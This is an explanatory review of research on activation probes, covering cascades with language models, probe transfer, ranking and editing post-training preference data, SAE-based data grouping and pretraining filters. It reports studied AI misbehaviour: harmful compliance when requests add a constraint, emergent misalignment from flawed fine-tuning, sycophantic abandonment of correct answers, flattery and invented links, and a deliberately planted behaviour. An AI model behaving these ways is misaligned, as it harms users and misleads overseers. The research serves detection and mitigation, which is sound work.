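A cascade uses a probe for the easy cases and a language model for the rest. The probe labels a text "no" if its score is below a lower threshold and "yes" if its score is above an upper one. The language model labels the texts in between.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending Flash 8% of inputs gave a lower error than either method alone. Their error measure counts a false flag on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The saving in cost is much clearer than the gain in accuracy, which is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap and the researchers explored the thresholds on the test data.

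Part of that saving disappears on a stored corpus, because the probed model has to be run on every text. Suppose this takes a tenth of the compute that a larger model would need to label the same text. Sending 8% of texts to the larger model would then bring the total to 10% + 8% = 18% of the compute needed to label everything with the larger model.

McKenzie and colleagues sent texts with probe scores near the median to a language model, then averaged its scores with the probe's. In one case, this cascade matched the performance of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model while running that model on only 40% of the texts. With their strongest language model, the cascade saved computation but did not beat the model alone.

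The median rule suits test sets that are half positive. In a corpus with 0.2% positives, nearly all texts around the median are clear negatives, so using a language model to check them would waste compute. McKenzie and colleagues do not recommend the rule for deployment either. For a rare concept, it makes more sense for the language model to check every text that the probe scores above a fairly low threshold. It can then remove false flags, but it cannot recover positives below the threshold. If the probe has 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate at that threshold, the language model would read only about 1.1% of the corpus, and the final labels would miss at least 57% of the positives. A long attack that mean pooling has diluted would also get a very low score and never reach the second stage.

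### Probes that predict wrong answers

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* studies probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct, a concept that is harder to identify from the text. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues trained more than 2,000 of these probes, usually on 1,800 examples each, while making the training data less and less like the test data.

In the leave-one-out setting, the training examples came from nine datasets other than the test set, including some with the same task. In the different-task settings, probes tested on answers to questions were trained only on summaries, and vice versa.

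The table reports the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality improves as the least trusted answers are removed. A perfect ranking of the answers scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The values are averages over three test sets with short answers (about two words) and three with long answers (about 37 words). The probe is a small neural network that reads the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

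| Training data | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Nine other datasets (leave-one-out) | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| No probe, only the probability the model gave its answer | 0.57 | −0.01 |

For short answers, the probe kept about three quarters of its performance in the leave-one-out setting and about half in the different-task settings. The model's own probability for its answer, which needs no training, did better than this probe in every setting except the first. For long answers, the probe kept almost none of its performance.

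Probes trained on the unfamiliar data itself worked well, so Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain the information but their relation to correctness changes from one dataset to another. For SciQ, a set of science questions, the rank correlation between a simple linear model's predictions and answer quality was 0.52 when the model was trained on SciQ, 0.46 with leave-one-out data and 0.25 with a different task. For PubMedQA, which has long answers to medical questions, the corresponding correlations were 0.35, −0.07 and −0.09.

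Correctness could still have one stable direction across datasets, as in the two-feature model, while each training set adds its own cues. In PubMedQA, an obvious candidate for such a cue is the lack of an explanation. Some answers were only "yes" or "no", and the automatic quality measure gave these low scores, so a probe could do fairly well there by detecting them.

Some of the failure on long answers came from the labels. The main experiments labelled answers with an automatic measure of factual consistency. When GPT-5 graded the PubMedQA answers for both training and testing instead, the ratio was 0.69 on the same dataset, 0.31 with leave-one-out data and 0.46 with a different task, compared with 0.39, 0.04 and 0.19 under the automatic measure. Performance still fell on unfamiliar data, but by a smaller proportion.

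Some design choices made little difference on the same dataset but a large difference on a different task. On the same dataset, averaging over the answer's tokens gave a ratio of 0.58, and reading only the last token gave 0.57. On a different task, the ratios were 0.25 and 0.09. The last layer did almost as well as the middle one on the same dataset, at 0.52, but fell to −0.05 on a different task. A test on held-out source texts would therefore give little help in choosing between these designs.

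### Why some probes carry over better

Training a probe on varied sources helps, at least when the concept is suitable. The stakes probe was trained on dozens of topics, four languages and several styles. The harmful-prompt probes of Wang and colleagues were trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, and failed on new ones. These studies differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but Stacey and colleagues varied the number of datasets while keeping the number of examples fixed. For short answers, training on nine datasets gave a ratio of 0.46, compared with 0.26 for one dataset with the same task. For long answers, nine datasets did not help under the automatic measure.

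The training set also has to vary in any property that will differ in the new data, such as length. The Gemini training data included attacks, ordinary traffic and harmless security questions, but almost no long inputs. More short examples would not have taught the attention probe how to divide its weights among 900,000 tokens.

Transfer probably also depends on how much of the concept is visible in the text. A reader can usually tell from a message that someone is describing a medical emergency, but can't tell whether a trivia answer is correct without already knowing the answer. In the stakes study's ToolACE data, a routine request for a share price could be high-stakes because the assistant was supplying a trading company, and the probe missed many cases that depended on such context. Deception can also be hard to identify from the text, since a false statement may be a lie or an honest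 mistake. The deception probes described earlier also transferred poorly until researchers used labels from the target data to choose the probes' directions.

Stacey and colleagues applied their probes to answers the model had produced, but most text in a corpus comes from people or other models. A model's activations may be different when it reads someone else's mistake than when it makes its own. For concepts like correctness or deceptive intent, good results on a model's own answers are therefore weak evidence that a probe will label other text reliably.

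The results look more different than they are because the studies use different measures. An AUROC of 0.916 and a recall of 43% describe similar probes on the same test sets, although the AUROC sounds far better. The Gemini results are error rates at thresholds chosen in advance, which is a harder test than ranking but closer to how people label a corpus. A prediction-rejection ratio isn't comparable to an AUROC either, because a random ordering has a ratio of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5.

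Before training a probe, it helps to have two people label a few dozen texts from the corpus using only the texts themselves. If they often disagree, the texts may not contain enough information to decide the label, or the definition may be too vague. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes tended to do worse on sets where people agreed less. But the probes also did badly on the Mental Health set, where people agreed 85% of the time. They flagged short posts such as "What's the schedule?" as high-stakes.

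## What happened when probes sorted whole post-training datasets?

Post-training turns a model that continues text into a chat assistant. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then uses preference pairs to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Researchers can rank all the pairs with a probe, edit the dataset, repeat the training and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A ranking can pass this test but fail a comparison with human judgments, or the reverse.

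### A direction from 150 requests

Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer released the training data and the saved versions from before DPO (the SFT version) and after it (the DPO version). The SFT version refused requests such as "Write a message spreading false information about a competitor". The DPO version also refused this one, but complied in 95 of 100 attempts when the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)". The effect was much weaker for most requests. Across 120 requests of this form from a collection of real chats, the DPO version gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time.

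To build a probe for this behaviour, Xiao and Aranguri had Grok, another language model, write 8,000 harmful requests in 400 subcategories. Both versions of the model answered each request 100 times with an added constraint and 100 times without one, and GPT-5-mini scored the answers for toxicity. They kept the 150 requests for which the DPO version gave toxic answers only with the constraint and the other version never did.

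For each of these, they paired a harmful answer from the DPO version with a harmless one from the SFT version. They ran both answers through the SFT version, averaged the layer-20 activations over each answer's tokens, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The mean of the 150 differences is the probe direction *v*. Each preference pair has a similar difference, *d*, and its score is the cosine between the two:

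d = a(accepted) − a(rejected)

score = v · d / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

A high score means the accepted answer differs from the rejected one in much the same way that the new harmful answers differ from the SFT version's refusals.

As a check, Xiao and Aranguri added twice *v* to the SFT version's activations as it answered. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a constraint, but barely rose on requests without one. They conclude that the direction represents this particular behaviour and not harmfulness in general. But the constraint may already bring the model closer to complying. A general push towards compliance could then also increase harmful answers only on those requests.

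### Removing pairs and swapping their labels

Xiao and Aranguri used the probe to rank all 378,341 preference pairs, removed the top-ranked pairs or swapped their accepted and rejected answers, and reran DPO from the SFT version. They compared the probe's ranking with a random one and two others. One used GPT-5-mini's ratings of how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. The other used gradients to estimate how strongly training on each pair would favour harmful answers to the 150 requests.

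The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after retraining, compared with 7.63% for the unedited dataset.

| Ranking | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 3,000 swapped | 12,000 swapped | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 7.68 | 5.16 | 4.96 |
| Gradient | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 2.57 | 2.51 |
| Language-model judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 6.89 | 4.63 | 3.73 |
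| Probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 6.38 | 6.33 | 1.66 |

Removing the probe's 30,000 top-ranked pairs, about 8% of the dataset, cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Both were the best results for edits of that size. But with only 3,000 removals, the probe cut the rate by a third, while the judge and the gradient method each cut it by half or more. With 12,000 swaps, the probe did worse than random selection. The pairs at the very top of its ranking were therefore not the ones that contributed most to the behaviour, as one would expect if extreme scores partly reflect a spurious cue.

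Part of the 78% reduction probably did not come from the probe, since swapping 30,000 random pairs cut the behaviour by 35%. Swapping also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 72.5% to 68–69% regardless of the ranking used. Removing pairs barely changed accuracy.

The reported error margins are at most half a percentage point, but they cover only the choice of test requests. Removing 12,000 random pairs gave 8.18%, and removing 30,000 gave 6.67%. Those margins don't explain a gap that large, so results probably also vary between training runs. The probe's lead over the judge at 30,000 removals is smaller than this gap, while the fall from 7.63% to 2.86% is far larger.

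Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes the search for the 150 requests. In that search, GPT-5-mini had to score 100 answers to each of 8,000 requests for each of four combinations. That is 3.2 million answers, compared with about 757,000 in the preference pairs. At the judge's price per answer, the search would have cost roughly $2,100. The judge needs no such search, so it may well have been the cheapest of the three for a single audit.

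### Harmful behaviour or compliance in general?

Xiao and Aranguri report that in each of the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer complies with the prompt and the rejected answer refuses. Four of these prompts ask for crude or sexual comedy about real or fictional people, and the other asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer is the refusal, even though one of the prompts asks only for a sarcastic critique of inconsistencies in a children's television show.

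Both ends of the ranking thus contrast an answer with a refusal, sometimes on mild requests. The source set makes this likely, because in all 150 of its pairs the harmful answer complied and the harmless one refused. The difference between the two answers therefore includes compliance as well as harm, as it did for the harm probes discussed earlier.

Whether the top five pairs are correctly labelled depends on what the label means. All five are correct if it means "rewards an answer over a refusal", but the mocking poem is debatable if it means "rewards compliance with a harmful request". Xiao and Aranguri set out to trace a narrower behaviour, which appears only when a request includes a harmless constraint. They note that the top-ranked prompts often contain detailed instructions on tone and format, which could play the same role, but five examples are too few to tell whether they do.

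The study reports no human-checked precision for the 30,000 pairs. A person checked 500 of the answers that GPT-5-mini had judged and agreed with it on 90.6% of them. That check supports the measurement of the model's behaviour after retraining, but it doesn't cover the ranking of the training data.

One control would be to remove pairs in which only the rejected answer contains a standard refusal phrase such as "I can't help with that". If this worked as well as the probe, a text search would be enough. Another would be to build the direction from harmless requests that some models answer and others refuse. If that direction selected mostly the same pairs, the original probe would be detecting compliance in general.

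### Four rankings and four sets of source models

The answers in the dataset came from 20 language models. GPT-4o graded several answers to each prompt. The highest-graded answer became the accepted one, and a random one of the others became the rejected one. Xiao and Aranguri calculated what share of each model's accepted answers fell in the top 3,000 pairs. They then removed every pair containing an answer from any of the four models with the highest shares.

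The table includes a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 difference vectors and keeps the highest similarity.

| Ranking | Four models removed | Their accepted answers | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | InternLM-2.5 20B and 7B, Gemma-2 27B and 9B | 99,004 | 2.33% |
| Highest of 150 similarities | InternLM-2.5 20B and 7B, Gemma-2 27B, GPT-4o | 92,622 | 1.17% |
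| Gradient | InternLM-2.5 7B and 1.8B, Yi 34B and 6B | 49,159 | 3.28% |
| Language-model judge | Yi 6B, Tulu-2 7B, Mistral 7B, MPT 7B | 32,099 | 3.03% |

The probe and the judge each picked four models, with no overlap, yet removing either group cut the harmful behaviour by at least 60%. Both deletions were large, since the models' accepted answers alone account for 8% to 26% of the dataset and the pairs in which they supplied the rejected answer were deleted too. Without a comparison that removes four randomly chosen models, the results cannot show which models were most responsible.

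### From influence functions to a dot product

Kowal and colleagues offer a derivation of why similarity between activations should predict the effect of training. It starts from influence functions, a statistical method for estimating how a trained model would change if one training example were given slightly more weight.

Let θ be the model's parameters, L(z) its loss on example z, and φ a measure of the behaviour of interest. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the trained parameters. At the end of ideal training, the gradient of the total loss is zero. Giving z a small extra weight ε disturbs this balance, and the parameters move until the gradient is zero again:

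H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0

Solving for dθ/dε and applying the chain rule gives the influence of z on the behaviour:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Kowal and colleagues turn this into a probe score in five steps.

1. They replace the behaviour with a concept. Usually φ is the loss on one particular answer, which tends to favour training examples that share words with it. They use the concept's activation on a test prompt instead, φ = *v* · a(test). They call the result Concept Influence.
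2. They treat H as the identity matrix, which ignores curvature. The influence becomes −∇φᵀ ∇L(z).
3. They write both gradients in terms of activations. If J is the matrix of derivatives of an activation with respect to the parameters, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the training example's activation, the influence is −vᵀ J(test) J(train)ᵀ g. Treating the product of the two J matrices as the identity leaves −v · g.
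4. They replace the gradient with a difference between two activations. Training pushes the activation in the direction −g, which makes the training answer y more likely. They approximate this push by the activation for y minus the activation for the model's current answer y′. This gives Projection Difference, v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].
5. They leave out the model's current answer. This gives Vector Filter, v · a(x, y), which is the ordinary score of a linear probe without its constant.

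(Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign after the first formula. Keeping it makes the fourth step easier to follow.)

Step 3 makes the boldest assumption, that a change in the activation on a training text carries over unchanged to every test prompt. This is least plausible when the text and the prompt are about different things. Steps 4 and 5 make substitutions without bounding the error they introduce. The derivation therefore explains why a probe score might predict the effect of training, but checking whether it does requires retraining.

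The last step matters when the model already behaves the way the example teaches. If the training answer and the model's current answer both score 5, Vector Filter gives the example a 5, while Projection Difference gives it a 0 because there is nothing new to learn. Xiao and Aranguri's score is similar to Projection Difference, but it uses the rejected answer instead of the model's own and a cosine instead of the dot product.

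Leaving out the current answer also saves time, because the model doesn't have to generate it. On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference 142, Concept Influence 1,170 and ordinary influence functions 1,161. The last two figures exclude the time needed to calculate the inverse Hessian. For a dataset the size of OLMo 2's, Vector Filter would need about six hours and influence functions about five days.

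### Flawed arithmetic and a useful 5%

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on bad examples from a narrow field makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. They used four datasets, on opinions, medical advice, code and arithmetic, each half sound and half flawed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and had a language model rate how "evil" Qwen's answers were. Then they removed the training examples with the highest scores and trained again.

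Vector Filter was competitive with influence functions on medical advice and opinions, where the flawed texts resemble the behaviour being measured. On the flawed arithmetic, it sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples. In one of these, a girl sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solution doubles 48 instead of halving it. The text contains nothing evil, so an accurate probe for evil should give it a low score. But training on such mistakes can make the model more evil, and the gradient-based methods were better at finding them. The probe therefore failed to predict the effect of training, even though its label was arguably right.

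The gradient-based methods were slower but worked better when the training texts differed from the test questions. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend the faster methods when the texts and questions are similar. Projection Difference did well in some cases where Vector Filter failed.

Vector Filter had its best result on OASST1, a public collection of assistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that Vector Filter rated safest produced the same conversation score of 67, with an evil score of 0.8.

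Some of the gain in safety may come from using less data, because evil scores tended to rise with the amount of data. A comparison with a random 5% would separate this effect from the effect of the probe's selection. Only about 2–3% of the collection is toxic. If that share also holds for the English conversations, at least 96% of the discarded examples would be harmless. A probe with a very high false positive rate can still pick a small safe subset, but it would be useless for finding the toxic examples.

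### When label accuracy and training effects differ

Retraining shows whether a selected set of examples contributes to a behaviour as a whole, but it gives little evidence about each example. In Xiao and Aranguri's experiment, removing 30,000 random pairs barely changed the harmful behaviour, so wrongly selected pairs could have gone unnoticed. If removing only 10,000 of the probe's top 30,000 pairs had caused the improvement, the other 20,000 could have been mistakes without visibly affecting the result. The harmful answers that remained could come from pairs the probe missed or have other causes.

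More accurate labels do not guarantee a better choice of data to remove. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on an equal mix of good and bad career advice. WildGuard, a text classifier for harmful content, separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998), while influence scores separated them less well (0.9171). Yet removing the fifth of the data with the highest influence scores reduced misalignment slightly more than removing the fifth that WildGuard scored highest.

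The gap was clearer when all the advice was bad, which meant a perfect yes-or-no label would be the same for every example. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the most influential fifth of the examples lowered this to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. Paulo and colleagues repeated the training 12 times for each condition, so chance affects these comparisons less than it would with a single run.

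The most influential examples tended to be confident and plainly wrong, such as advice to learn only outdated programming languages. One of the least influential examples recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience.

Influence also varied between models. On car advice, the rank correlations between different models' influence scores were mostly 0.3–0.6, and on career and education advice some were negative. Between two training runs of the same model, the correlations were 0.75–0.85. Bad advice gets the same label whichever model is trained on it, so no single set of concept labels can predict the effect on every model.

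A dataset can teach a behaviour that almost none of its examples show. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the rate at which OLMo 3 gives up a correct answer when a user objects rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. They ranked the roughly 260,000 preference pairs with Xiao and Aranguri's method, but removing as many as 60,000 had little effect.

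Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs in which a user corrected a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in. The tendency to give in seems to come from the models that wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, and the larger model was 22.5 times as likely to give in. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time. When the researchers swapped the accepted and rejected answers, the rate fell to 0.6%.

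About 75,000 random pairs of this type were enough to reproduce the full model's behaviour, so deleting 60,000 from the whole dataset left plenty. The test also differed slightly from the original because Blank and colleagues computed part of the direction with the DPO version's activations, a variant that Xiao and Aranguri had found weaker. But even with perfect labels for pairs that show a model giving in, there would have been almost nothing to remove.

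Training can also succeed with poor labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) trained a probe on 500 labelled preference pairs and used it to choose the better answer in 50,000 unlabelled pairs. With Qwen 3 0.6B, the probe was right on 58% to 75% of pairs, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. Models trained on the probe's labels did better than models trained directly on the 500 pairs. In most settings, they were competitive with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many labelled pairs.

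Part of the explanation is that even at 57.7% accuracy, the lowest of the three figures, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 7,700 in 50,000, far more than the original 500 pairs. Random errors largely cancel during training, but if errors share a cause, such as a preference for longer answers, the model would learn that preference too.

### Grouping training data by SAE feature

Grouping training examples by SAE features can bring up behaviours that nobody thought to look for.

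Kowal and colleagues grouped the misaligned-opinions data by the features active on each example, then added up the influence of the examples in each group. For a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge, ordinary influence functions selected groups about legal terms, tax relief and dining, while Concept Influence selected groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime. When they removed whole groups and retrained, the groups chosen by Concept Influence also had more effect on the evil trait. But the top fifth of the features covered about 70% of the training examples, so deleting a few groups can remove much of the dataset.

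Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, grouped the pairs in Dolci, the preference dataset used for OLMo 3, to predict what a model would learn from them. They first combined features that tend to be active together. Then they grouped the pairs by which features appeared in either answer, ignoring which answer was the accepted one. For each feature in a pair, they recorded +1 if it was active only in the accepted answer, −1 if only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Averaging these values over a set of related features gives a number u for each pair, and the statistic for a group is:

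Δ = average u inside the group − average u outside it

Suppose the features concern refusal, and u averages −0.30 for requests involving fiction and −0.05 for all other pairs. Then Δ is −0.25, so training should make the model less likely to refuse when a request involves fiction. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes general differences, such as accepted answers being longer.

Bhalla and colleagues kept a result only if Δ had the same sign in two separate halves of the data, then ranked the remaining results by size. The sign check is a weak filter on its own, because the signs would agree half the time even if there were no effect. A spurious cue present throughout the dataset would also pass it.

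To test the predictions, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci and measured how the features in its answers changed. The predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the actual ones (R² = 0.9). A second version, which grouped the pairs by their prompts, explained 58%. Its groups often contained only about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs.

These figures show that the method can predict changes in features, but they do not test whether the features' descriptions are accurate. GPT-5-mini wrote the descriptions after reading examples, and the researchers checked them by browsing. If a feature described as "refusal" responded to any apology, R² would be the same, because the same feature supplies both the prediction and the measurement.

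Reading the groups did reveal pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a shorter account of the same study, describes a prompt that is set in a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a dealer. The accepted answer plays along and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model was more willing to answer harmful requests presented as fiction. Another group, which probably no one would have thought to train a probe for, consisted of stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die of the smell.

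Finding a group did not always lead to a fix. The model learned to add links, nearly all of them invented, on sensitive topics and to flatter users who proposed nonsensical theories of physics. Goodfire reports that its interventions only partly reduced these behaviours.

Bhalla and colleagues also planted a behaviour by altering the data for 5% of the prompts so that answers mentioned goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers, and several interventions greatly reduced this. Goodfire presents the experiment as evidence that the method can both find and fix a problem. But the researchers built the direction for their interventions from new examples of the planted trait, so they already knew what to look for in this part of the test. A stricter test would have one team plant a behaviour and another search for it without being told what it was.

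## What happened when probe labels were used on web text for pretraining?

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a corpus made up mostly of web pages. These corpora run to trillions of tokens, so a classifier that labels all of them must use very little compute per token. Developers have used such classifiers to select text for training and to filter out unwanted text.

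### A filter for educational pages

FineWeb is a public collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how its developers selected the most educational pages. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality. They then used 410,000 of these scores to train a linear regression that predicts a page's score from a small frozen model's embedding of the page. This is essentially a linear probe on a small model, except that it predicts a grade instead of a yes or no.

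Scoring the whole collection took 6,000 hours on H100 chips. The selected pages became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9% of the original.

The classifier had an F1 of 82% at a threshold of 3 on the 50,000 pages held out from training, with Llama's scores treated as correct. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) cites a much lower macro F1 of 0.50 for the same classifier. Macro F1 averages the F1 for each class, and the classes here appear to be the six separate scores. The classifier was therefore much better at deciding whether a page should score at least 3 than at reproducing its exact score. The 82% is weak evidence of how well the classifier works at other thresholds, such as the score of 2 that the Tahakom developers used for Arabic pages.

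The recipe is still in use. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) followed it closely for German, using 500,000 pages scored by a newer Llama model.

### Topic, format and style

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats to see which ones the FineWeb-Edu filter favours. The filter selected pages on science and technology, health, history and politics more often than average, as well as reference articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums.

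To measure how much these preferences matter, they trained 1-billion-parameter models on different selections from the same corpus. One selection copied the filter's mix of topics and formats but drew pages at random within each category.

| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 30.3% | 51.6% |
| Random pages in the filter's mix of topics and formats | 33.2% | 53.8% |
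| Pages chosen by the filter | 34.3% | 54.2% |

The mix alone accounted for 84% of the filter's average gain. The exact share is uncertain because the last two rows differ by only 0.4 points, but most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right kinds of page. Telling good pages from bad ones of the same kind added little. The mix accounted for only 35% of the gain from a different filter, DCLM-fasttext, so the pattern does not hold for quality filters in general.

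Labels that favor certain topics can still be correct, since science articles may well be more educational than pages about games. But filtering by those labels can hurt a model that needs other kinds of text. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the filter lowered accuracy from 57.5% to 56.0%.

The filter also responds to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change the presentation but not the information. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages rose past the threshold of 3, a large share for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text. Part of the increase may be deserved, because a page with less clutter can be easier to learn from.

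Some of the classifier's errors come from Llama, the language model that supplied its training labels, and an F1 measured against Llama's scores cannot detect them. In the same study, three students rated each of 100 pages using the instructions given to Llama, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than Llama's. The gap may be smaller for ordinary pages, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

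Filters like this can improve a model even if their labels describe quality poorly. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that the classifiers mainly select text that is far from the low-quality examples, and that the gains do not come from selecting pages that resemble the high-quality ones. Training on the selected text sometimes worked better than training on the high-quality examples. As with contrast pairs, the choice of negative examples strongly affects what the classifier selects.

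### Finding medical tokens in web text

Rathi and Radford trained models on FineWeb-Edu and used a probe to filter out medical text. They wanted the models to know little medicine but still know related subjects such as biology, as a stand-in for removing dangerous knowledge. They filtered individual tokens because an ordinary page can contain a few sentences of medical information.

1. As outlined earlier, they used language models to pick out medical features by their descriptions, in this case from the 16,000 or so features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Dropping any description that scored below 0.9 on an automatic quality test left 600.
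2. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features were at least four standard deviations above their mean activation. A single feature was not enough, because a biochemistry term could activate a general health feature.
3. They spread the label to neighbouring tokens with any positive activation on a medical feature, and repeated this until no more labels changed. In "insert the catheter", the label could thus spread from "catheter" to the other two words.
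4. They applied these rules to 128,000 documents, about three quarters of them academic papers and the rest web pages, and sampled 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.
5. They trained a linear probe on these tokens. It read the activations of two small language models, one of which processed the text from left to right and the other from right to left. Later words can matter because "virus" may refer to a disease or to malicious software.
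6. They ran the probe over the pretraining corpus.

Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the labels of a method that needs more compute. Rathi and Radford used it to save compute and to avoid the weaknesses of SAE features as classifiers. They also hoped that the probe would learn the general pattern behind the labels without copying all of the labels' errors.

The choice of model to probe made a large difference. On web pages, a probe on ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose 395-million-parameter model, had an F1 of 0.812. A probe on two 61-million-parameter models trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 0.880. Adding medical papers to their training data and increasing their size to 224 million parameters raised the F1 to 0.894.

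### What the two F1 scores measure

Rathi and Radford also trained a probe to label whole documents, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4. Its F1 was higher than the token probe's, but they tested each probe against labels from the same source as its training labels.

| | Token probe | Document probe |
|---|---|---|
| Labels treated as correct | SAE rules | Claude Sonnet 4 |
| F1 on held-out papers and web pages | 0.856 | 0.922 |
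| F1 on web pages only | 0.894 | 0.941 |

Neither score measures accuracy as people would judge it. A token probe that copied every mistake of the SAE rules would have an F1 of 1, and correcting those mistakes would lower its score. Comparing the two scores also doesn't show whether the token labels or the document labels are better, because each score uses different reference labels.

Human judges would also need to know what counts as medical. Rathi and Radford based their definition mainly on the content of medical exams. The definition includes virology, disease and neurological disorders, but leaves out epidemiology, public health, psychiatry and pregnancy. A passage about how a virus spreads through a city could reasonably be labelled medical or non-medical.

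The token score also probably comes from a test set with far more medical text than the corpus. Rathi and Radford give the probe's error rate as 11%. If this and the F1 of 0.894 describe the same web test set, between 46% and 57% of its tokens would be medical. A probe with a recall of 89.4% and a false positive rate of 10.6% would have about this F1 on a test set where half the tokens are medical. In a corpus where 15% of tokens are medical, its precision would be only about 60%, even if the SAE labels are treated as correct.

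### What the filter removed

During training, Rathi and Radford either ignored the model's prediction errors on flagged tokens or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. Replacing them had the larger effect. An unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to reach the same loss on medical text as a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained this way. It needed about 1/30 of the compute to match one trained with whole documents removed.

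One reason for the gap is that medical text is scattered across documents. The token probe labelled at least one token as medical in about 77% of documents. The document probe flagged 18% of documents, and the SAE rules labelled only half the tokens in those as medical. Removing the flagged documents therefore removes much non-medical text and leaves the medical passages in the other 82%.

Rathi and Radford used the SAE rules to remove unrelated tokens from the medical texts on which they measured loss, so the figure of 7,000 may not reflect any medical topic that the rules failed to recognise. The filter would tend to leave such a topic in the training data, but the test would tend to exclude it.

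Multiple-choice exams avoid this problem because their questions don't depend on the SAE labels. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but their scores in non-medical subjects hardly changed, apart from a small drop in biology. This is good evidence that the labels covered most of the medical knowledge a model of this size would otherwise learn. It doesn't show that most flagged tokens were medical, because removing some non-medical text can leave a model's performance almost unchanged.

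In another comparison, Rathi and Radford set each probe's threshold so that it flagged 20% of tokens. Probes that agreed more closely with the SAE labels were better filters, so those labels were at least accurate enough to guide improvements to the probe.

### How much do wrong labels matter?

To simulate a worse classifier, Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the final labels. If a share *e* of the labels is already wrong and each label is flipped with probability *r*, the new error rate is:

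e(1 − r) + (1 − e)r

Flipping 5% of the labels would raise an error rate from 11% to about 15%. In models with up to 521 million parameters, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Further flips did less damage once the error rate was high.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop in an experiment where the true labels were known. The researchers trained a small model on English and Spanish stories and tried to keep it from learning Spanish by removing the Spanish ones. When they left in even a few, the model became much better at predicting Spanish. Their own method lets labelled Spanish text change only one part of the network, which they delete after training. This method was less sensitive to missed stories, because unlabelled Spanish text also changed mainly that part.

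Lowering the threshold reduces missed text but increases false flags. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that removed over 8% of the training data. It had 98% recall and 44% precision, so more than half of what it flagged was flagged by mistake. Rathi and Radford found that with enough compute, flagging more tokens gave a better trade-off between reducing medical performance and preserving performance elsewhere, although general performance also fell somewhat.

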